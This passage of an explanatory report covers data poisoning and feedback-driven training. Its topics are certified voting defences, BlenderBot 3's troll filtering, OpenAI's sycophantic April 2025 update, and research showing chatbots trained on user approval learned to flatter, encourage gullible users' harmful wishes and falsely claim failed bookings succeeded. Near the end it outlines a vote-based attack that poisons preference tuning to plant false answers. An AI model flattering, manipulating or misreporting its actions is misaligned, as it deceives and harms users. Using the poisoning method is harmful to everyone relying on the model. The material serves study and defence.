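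Staying under 9.1% does not guarantee success either. Kearns and Li prove that for a finite set of rules, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if the malicious share is below a quarter of *e*, or 2.5% in this example, but finding that rule may take impossibly long. A learner that sees only one kind of example faces much stricter limits. If it sees only good mail and has to learn which of 100 yes-or-no features good mail must have or lack, it can't guarantee an error rate of 10% or less once about 0.1% of its examples are malicious.

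SpamBayes did badly by this standard. The 101 attack messages were about 2% of the mail labelled "spam". At that level, the theory rules out only error rates below about 2%, but SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good mail. Most of that damage came from the way it learned, so a better method might have avoided it.

### Letting separate models vote

One better method limits how much any single training example can affect the system. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into slices, train a separate model on each slice, and have the models vote on every decision. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice based only on its content, so adding a message does not move the others. Each added message therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

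Suppose 100 models judge an email, and 70 vote "good" and 30 "spam". Adding 19 poisoned messages to the training data can switch at most 19 votes, so "good" still wins by at least 51 to 49, whatever the messages contain. A twentieth could produce a tie. Altering an existing message counts as two changes because it removes one message and adds another, possibly in a different slice of the data. The guarantee therefore covers up to 19 added messages or nine altered ones.

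The guarantee is also stated as a number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the data, which is useful because some experiments on language models suggest that the number can matter more. But it applies to one decision at a time and gives hardly any protection when the vote is close. It also means only that the poison would not change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

The price is accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the number of added or removed examples that at least half the test images could withstand:

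| Data | Slices | Changes withstood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 96% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 56% |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. With photographs, using more slices made the models so poor that their votes scattered and the guarantee weakened too.

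A spam filter would probably fall between the two. To withstand the 101 dictionary messages, it would need at least 203 models that all agree, each trained on a separate slice of about 49 of the original 10,000 messages. That might be enough mail for a model that only counts words. Regular retraining would also take little compute, since each new message affects only one model. But an attacker who sends another 101 messages every week would soon exceed what any fixed number of slices could withstand, unless the filter also discarded old mail.

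### Guarantees for systems that keep updating

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study attackers who never stop. In their model, the system updates after every example, and each example has a fixed chance of coming from an attacker who knows the system's exact current state and chooses the input that would then do the most damage. The attacker's inputs must stay within known limits, such as the ends of a rating scale. Their method calculates a certificate, which is an upper limit on the average damage any such attacker can do in the long run.

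The calculation works like bookkeeping. The researchers assign a number, or balance, to every possible state of the system. They then look for a ceiling such that, in every state and for every input the attacker might choose,

damage now + expected balance after the update − balance now ≤ ceiling

Over a long period the changes in the balance cancel out, so the average damage cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds for every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of. It is hard to find balances that give a low ceiling.

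For example, the running score described earlier moves a tenth of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings vary as before, but 5% of ratings come from an attacker who can enter any value from 1 to 5. Without the attacker, the score's typical distance from the honest average of 3 is 0.23. With a balance proportional to the squared distance from 3, the method limits the typical distance to at most 0.30, however the attacker times the false ratings.

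Developers can also use certificates to choose a system's settings. Smaller updates give an attacker less influence but make the system learn more slowly. Bose and colleagues look for settings that balance ordinary performance against the certified limit on damage. They tested this on simple image sorting, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on a model that learned to score chatbot answers for helpfulness. In the image tests, three kinds of simulated attack all did less damage than the certified limit.

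ServiceNow says the approach can protect the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. But the reward model that Bose and colleagues tested was very simple. A ready-made language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the reward model learned only how much weight to give each number. The researchers left deep learning, in which training adjusts many layers of weights at once, to future work.

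A limit on the damage is also a weaker guarantee than recovery. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when a system that learns from successive batches of data is still guaranteed to approach the best possible model. They looked at a common family of methods that limit how far each update may move the weights. If an attacker poisons a steady share of the batches and pushes them in a consistent direction, no method in this family can guarantee that result in every case. The poisoned batches look just like a real change in the data, so the system faces the same dilemma as a spam filter, where a rule strict enough to block the poison would also block what the system needs to learn.

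Less persistent attacks are easier to defend against. Hu and Duan show that if only a few batches are poisoned, the system can catch the harmful ones by comparing consecutive updates, even when the poison is extreme. If the poisoning is frequent but adds only limited random noise, the system can still approach the right answer.

### Why large models are harder to protect

The voting method works with any kind of model, but it requires a lot of computation when each voter is a language model. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 slices and trained a version on each. In the median case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the group choose a different valid tool.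 But running all 500 versions in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them simultaneously would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

Retraining only the last three layers of each version made the answers about six times faster. It also cut the group's accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median guarantee from 249 examples to 163.

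Voting is also harder with longer answers. A spam filter chooses between a few labels, but a language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. If the models vote on whole sentences, their wording rarely matches exactly. If they vote on each token, every model has to wait for the result before continuing, and a single changed token can invalidate the guarantee for everything after it.

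Ghitu and Wicker measured how quickly the protection runs out in preference tuning, where the poison would come from people's judgements of answers. With 20 slices, they could guarantee that about the first eight tokens would stay the same if one example was poisoned, but only roughly the first token if nine were. When they only ruled out a particular harmful answer, the guarantee covered more tokens, but still only eight or nine with nine poisoned examples.

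Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert chosen names and topics, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the group. All these results cover only poison in the examples used for further training. The voting models share the same original model, so poison in its earlier training data would affect all of them.

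## BlenderBot 3: learning from a public that includes trolls

On 5 August 2022, six years after Microsoft withdrew Tay, Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to any adult in the United States so that it could train later versions on the conversations. The chatbot could search the web and keep notes about the person it was talking to. Meta expected some users to be trolls, and its researchers had already begun to study how a model could learn from the other users.

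On the website described in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), users could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so the user could type a correction.

In an earlier trial with paid participants, the team compared different kinds of feedback. An older model gave good replies 33% of the time. Training on ratings alone raised this to 38% at best, and training on better replies that participants suggested raised it to 40%. The best result, 47%, came from combining ratings with corrections to particular steps, such as a badly worded web search.

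The bot also had several protections. A keyword list and a safety classifier (a separate model trained to recognise unsafe messages) checked what both the user and the bot wrote. If either found a problem, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared replies for topics such as self-harm and COVID-19. Users had to promise not to provoke offensive statements. Most importantly, the model's weights did not change while people talked to it. Meta planned to retrain it in large batches, and Shuster and colleagues wrote that no retrained version should go live until someone had studied its safety.

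### The first weekend

Embarrassing replies appeared online within days. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the bot apparently said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". According to Information Age, it claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Futurism's *Chatty Cathy* reported that the bot had called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "a bad person", and wrote that the bot had "learned to be a racist conspiracist" in a weekend.

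The bot cannot have learned this from that weekend's users in any lasting way, because its weights did not change. It could save a remark in its notes, but those were about the person it was talking to. The offensive replies more likely came from its original training data, which included Reddit discussions, or from leading questions. The claim about Trump may have come from an old web page, since Shuster and colleagues had noticed that the bot tended to copy from search results, even outdated ones.

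Meta kept the bot online. Research director Joelle Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but defended public testing in a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate.

That figure was probably much too low. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later paid people to rate a sample of messages from the first three and a half months. The raters found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, while users had flagged 0.1%. The raters also judged as good 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

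As with Tay, the people who tried the bot before its launch were unrepresentative of those who used it later. Meta had recruited a small group of users through advertisements, and a much smaller share of their conversations was hostile. After the launch, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg, which Xu and colleagues attributed partly to news coverage and social media.

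### Judging the message or the user

A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), compared ways of filtering out trolls. The model had to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from users, some of whom lied.

One approach checks each message separately. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. If a prediction contradicts the user's label, the filter removes the message or reverses the label. A softer version keeps every message but trains towards a mixture of the user's label and the model's prediction, so a doubtful label has less influence.

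The alternative is to look at everything a user has done. The filter counts how often a user's labels contradict the predictions, and drops all of that user's data if the share is above a limit. A combined method drops the worst users this way and then checks the remaining messages one by one. Another method gives each message a blended score and removes those that score too low:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

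Trust in a label is the probability the model assigns to it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the message gets relative to the user's record.

Suppose a troll labels ten messages, nine of them correctly, and marks the tenth, an insult, as safe. The model gives each sound label a trust of 0.9 and the false one 0.3. With α at 0.5, the false label scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. The methods treat this troll as follows:

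| Method | Nine sound labels | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Check each message | Kept | Removed |
| Drop users with over 30% contradictions | Kept | Kept |
| Drop users with over 5% contradictions | Removed | Removed |
| Drop users over 30%, then check each message | Kept | Removed |
| Blended score | Kept | Kept |

Here the filter keeps the lie because the troll has a good record, but a habitual troll's bad record helps the filter catch subtle lies. If another user gives nine false labels with a trust of 0.3 and a tenth that is subtle enough to get 0.6, checking each message separately would miss the tenth. The blended method removes it because its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

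To measure this, Ju and colleagues assigned messages written and labelled by paid workers to imaginary users, about ten messages each. Each run had only 200 training messages. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels. In a harder version, the trolls (called "gaslight" trolls) sent only unsafe messages that were difficult to recognise and labelled them all safe. The researchers then tested the trained model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to errors on safe and unsafe ones.

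| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Mix labels with predictions | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Remove suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, every method that removed data did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suspected this was because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages.

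The researchers also tested two of the methods on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The blended score identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone did. This supports the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, though the messages came from only 81 conversations.

### What the conversations taught the bot

Meta eventually collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of the participants as adversarial because the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations. Paid raters judged 83% of the bot's messages good, but only 66% of the humans'. Training a small version of the bot to imitate everything people had written lowered its share of good replies, as scored by another model, from 83% to 79%.

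The researchers got better results by training a reward model to predict whether people would approve of a message. They used it to grade the bot's past replies, then used the grades for preference tuning. After three rounds, paid raters judged 94.4% of the full-sized bot's replies good, up from 85.3%, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. This comparison used only conversations that were safe up to that point, so it is weak evidence of how the new version, BlenderBot 3x, handled trolls. In 957 live conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its messages, compared with 2.1% before.

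Filtering out suspicious users helped only a little. A reward model trained on users' ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and removing users whose ratings often contradicted its predictions raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on about 23,000 ratings from paid workers was right 88.8% of the time, even though users had supplied four times as many ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because the test also used paid workers' judgements.

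Trolls sometimes rated the bot honestly. In adversarial conversations, the paid raters approved of 81% of the messages that users liked and 77% of the messages without feedback, so a thumbs-up was weak evidence that a message was good. But they approved of only 36% of the messages that users had marked as off topic, so many of those complaints were probably sincere. A filter that discarded everything from abusive users would lose this information.

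Learning from graded replies did not make the bot safer either. In the most hostile conversations, the small version's replies were safe 64% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards. Xu and colleagues then trained it to answer unsafe messages with a standard refusal. This made almost all its replies safe, but the bot also refused in harmless conversations, and its share of good replies fell from 90% to 40%. They fixed this by varying the refusals so that they mentioned the topic and by training the bot not to refuse in safe conversations. Its replies were then safe 99.6% of the time, and the share of good replies returned to 90%.

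### Feedback in ordinary chats

BlenderBot 3 is long out of date, and researchers now have large collections of conversations between chatbots and people using them for everyday tasks. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 82% of follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Some users complained after the model correctly refused a request.

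Praise can be misleading too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users often praised a model for complying with an improper request. When they trained two small models to favour the kind of answers people had praised over the kind they had criticised, one model improved on some tests, but the other gained almost nothing on simple questions and got worse on harder ones.

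Users' messages can be more useful than their approval or disapproval. In Jin, Xu and colleagues' *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a team that included some of BlenderBot 3's developers had a model rewrite its answers in response to users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the new versions. This improved its score on users' requests by 2.5 points when the team kept every rewrite, and by 23.4 points when they used reward models to select the good ones, a method that filters answers rather than users. The team also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount from ten, which is a reason to be careful about excluding people.

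### Honest outliers and patient attackers

These filters can't always distinguish an honest person with unusual opinions from a troll. In the example above, the numbers would be the same if the tenth label came from someone who sincerely thought the insult was harmless banter. Someone who disagrees with the majority often enough would lose all their labels.

The results from Ju and colleagues suggest that this drawback could be serious. Their best method against ordinary trolls caught 83% of the false labels, but 46% of the labels it removed were correct. In a set of 200 labels, 80 of them false, it would remove about 66 false labels and 57 correct ones. The trolls supplied only about 20 correct labels, so at least 37 of the correct labels removed came from helpers, more than a third of the helpers' labels. The filter was still worthwhile because the false labels did more damage. But the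 test gave every message one correct label, and the researchers did not discuss honest users who disagree about what is offensive.

Later work confirms the problem. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two sets of opinions, in which 15% and 19% of the participants were known spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which can often match the majority's. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of participants. *NUTMEG* (2025) is designed to separate spam from disagreements that a whole group shares. It worked well in simulations, but it can work poorly when too few members of a minority have rated an item.

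The choice of who rates which replies can affect what a model learns, even if everyone rates honestly. In *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026), Liu, Guo and Conitzer used people's past ratings to choose who would judge which chatbot replies. All the ratings were genuine, and each person rated the same number of replies as before. In one test, this raised the share of replies that the trained model called unsafe from 16% to 72%, though in another it rose only from 0% to 5%. A filter that removes more people from some topics than from others could have a similar effect by accident.

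Patient attackers can earn trust with honest labels and then use it to get a few false ones accepted. Attackers can also open new accounts, which have no bad record. *Users as Annotators* (2025) presents a more recent method that estimates how attentive each user is, but it still assumes that attentiveness stays the same from one question to the next. The paper suggests estimating it separately for each answer, which might catch careless moments but not necessarily deliberate lies.

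Ju and colleagues had no solution for gaslight trolls, attackers who build up trust, and called this failure a realistic problem for future research. They also left open whether errors would accumulate or correct themselves over many rounds of learning. They mentioned, but did not test, asking trusted users to deal with the trolls, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandals.

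## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: learning to flatter from users' ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI attributed the flattery to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody had attacked the model, and most of the ratings were presumably honest.

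Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model praises users, agrees with them or abandons a correct answer when they object. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account, says that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

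### Several rewards added together

OpenAI did not change the model, GPT-4o, in the middle of conversations. It released new versions, including five major updates in the year after the launch in May 2024. To train each one, it scored the model's answers with several reward signals. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff decide how much each signal counts towards the total. (This weighting is separate from the model's weights.)

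The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

For example, someone might ask ChatGPT about a business plan with a serious flaw. A plain answer would point out the flaw, while a flattering one would call the plan brilliant.

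| Illustration | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total with 80% primary, 20% ratings | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Total with 50% primary, 50% ratings | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each answer's score on each signal is unchanged, but the flattering answer wins under the second weighting. The lead switches when ratings make up 40% of the total. The example also shows how changes can pass separate tests and still cause trouble together, as OpenAI suspects happened. If ratings start at 20% of the total and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the plain answer ahead by 0.73 to 0.705. Both together raise the share to 50%, and the flattering answer wins, as the last row of the table shows.

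Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard mathematical description, it multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain answers by

e^(difference in reward ÷ τ)

where e is about 2.718 and τ sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering at first and τ is 0.02. With the 50–50 weighting, the difference is 0.05 and the share of flattering answers rises to about 58%. With the 80–20 weighting, it falls below 0.1%.

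*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this kind of amplification in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result as showing that whether training increases or decreases agreement with the user depends on how agreement correlates with reward in the answers the model already gives. Roughly, if answers that endorse the user's view earn more reward on average than the rest, training produces more of them.

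It is unclear how much of the April problem came from ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Employees were blunter, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The best check would be to compare the update with a version trained without the new ratings signal, but neither account mentions such a test. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

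### Four days in use

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. This change could reduce the harm quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

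The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. In March he had also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The new ratings signal cannot explain all of the flattery, because some of it came earlier.

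The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and they do not show how much harm any one training signal did.

### Why the tests missed it

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec told models to avoid it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

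The company also gave several candidate versions to a small number of users. They preferred the answers from the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. But this trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because the company was judging the model by much the same reactions that had helped to train it.

Experienced staff also talked to each new model before launch, and some said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Their sources said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a discussion channel about its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were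 good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It said it would give more weight to testers' judgement, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and improve its offline tests and user trials. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and to let people choose between personalities.

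The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones.

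These are large improvements by OpenAI's own measure. The company did not say whether the same grader scored the answers in training and in testing. If the same grader was used for both, the model might partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. OpenAI also kept using users' preferences in training. It continuously trained GPT-5's router, the component that chooses which model answers, on signals such as which responses people preferred and whether answers were correct.

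By late 2025, customers could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance, a problem related to but distinct from sycophancy. It has reported less consistently on sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the default models it released that August, includes results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

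The 2026 report does compare the new models with several small updates from earlier that year, so OpenAI now publishes results for changes that it might once have barely announced. The report also describes another conflict between tests. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages followed OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor, but trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI noted those trials, released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The trials are better evidence than the 2025 trial because they concern what the model did rather than whether people liked it. Outsiders still cannot tell whether testers' unease alone would now stop a launch.

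### Flattery in later models

Independent studies suggest that sycophancy remains common. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. In each message, a user described a decision and which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's choice than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

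Researchers at Stanford University repeated tests of 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Губайловский reported in Russian, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared from the new models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so both may be right. Neither is evidence that the industry has solved the problem.

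*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller recent models, by asking it factual questions and then repeatedly challenging its answers. With no special instructions, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time. Telling it to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised this to 81.9%, so it could resist pressure much better than it did by default. Telling it to agree and validate lowered its accuracy to 8.7%.

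Ratings are probably not the main source of this tendency. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Once the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers, but before any preference tuning, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and sometimes reduced it. This fits the ChatGPT case, since GG was already sycophantic before the new signal arrived and OpenAI said that ratings probably amplified a shift. The open models did not learn from the live ratings of a mass public, however, so the study cannot show how far such ratings could push a model.

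### Users who are easy to manipulate

A model that learns from approval might go well beyond flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this a few months before the ChatGPT incident, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users. They designed the feedback so that harmful answers could earn approval.

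The model learned to win the simulated users' approval within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In political ones, it agreed with even the most extreme opinions. It learned to claim that it had bought a ticket when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what the tool had done. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were considering something harmful.

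Every user is unlikely to reward such behaviour, so for the therapy conversations Williams and colleagues made only some users easy to manipulate, while the others approved of sound advice. Background descriptions gave the model clues, for example that one person was gullible and depended on the chatbot while another made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that those users were gullible.

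Even such a small group can affect what a model learns if the model can recognize its members. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% only of sound advice. If the model must treat everyone alike, sound advice wins approval 98% of the time and encouragement only 2%, so training favors sound advice for everyone. A model that can tell the groups apart gets approval every time by encouraging the 2% and giving the other users sound advice. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer.

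One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix in examples from standard safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. These tests were poor at finding the problem in any case. When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

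The other remedy was a filter, a second language model that read each conversation and removed those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. Unlike the filters for BlenderBot 3, which looked for unreliable labels or users, this one judged the assistant's answers. It often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful.

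These experiments show what such training can do, but not how often it does so in real products. The simulated users were crude, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in the harmful-advice task was unrealistic. Testing the therapy conversations on real people would have raised ethical problems. The researchers did find similar effects in other models, including one with 27 billion weights.

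### Approval as evidence and as a goal

OpenAI still considers ratings "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. BlenderBot 3 gives some support for this, since its users' complaints about off-topic replies were more informative than their praise.

Critics say approval is the wrong thing to train for. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models exploit the quirks of the people who judge them "rather than actually improving the responses". Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

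Studies of users suggest that both sides are partly right. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one they had told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Ratings may therefore discourage extreme flattery, although this did not happen in OpenAI's own trial. But Naveed and Fain found that people rated an assistant that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default one, while extra flattery made no significant difference. Training on such ratings would probably discourage useful disagreement even if it did not reward extra flattery.

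The harm also depends on who is using the chatbot. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it gave them useful information despite being sycophantic. A more sycophantic version did not bring them closer. Of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would instead push people further towards what they already wanted to do. The experiment mostly involved economic decisions, so the result is reassuring about the average user but is weak evidence about someone in a mental health crisis.

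Ratings seem most useful for finding faults. A developer can examine an answer that got a thumbs-down without training the model to avoid every thumbs-down. Using ratings as a reward is riskier, because it requires a separate measure of accuracy strong enough to outweigh them, and even that protects only against faults it can detect. Cursor relies more on what programmers do with its model's work, but that can be a misleading sign of quality too. People can also rate answers dishonestly, though OpenAI did not report this in this case.

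Business goals can increase the pressure to please users even when training doesn't use ratings. GPT-5 was less flattering, and some users complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

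## Small numbers of poisoned examples: one user's votes and planted web pages

Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a few false votes can sometimes matter, even among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Honest data protects a model well when it covers the same question as the false data, but much less when it is about something else.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only send messages to a chatbot and vote on its replies. Votes can reward a falsehood only if the model states it, so the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. If the company later uses these votes for preference tuning, the model may start giving the false answer to other people who ask an ordinary question.

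### Why the model has to waver

Most of the experiments used a kind of preference tuning called KTO, which learns from individual votes. For each rated answer, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*))

Here *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before tuning, so it rises as the answer becomes more likely. *z* measures how far the model's answers have moved overall, β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After a thumbs-up, training lowers the loss by making that answer more likely.

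A simplified calculation shows why an even split helps the attacker. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability *p* and the true one otherwise. The attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which is in a share *p* of attempts. Each reward pushes the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, because a model that already gives the false answer every time can't be pushed further towards it. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%.

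It is easy to get current models to give a false statement about half the time. When Hillel and colleagues asked for a random choice, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave it 47%. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies.

### What a few hundred votes changed

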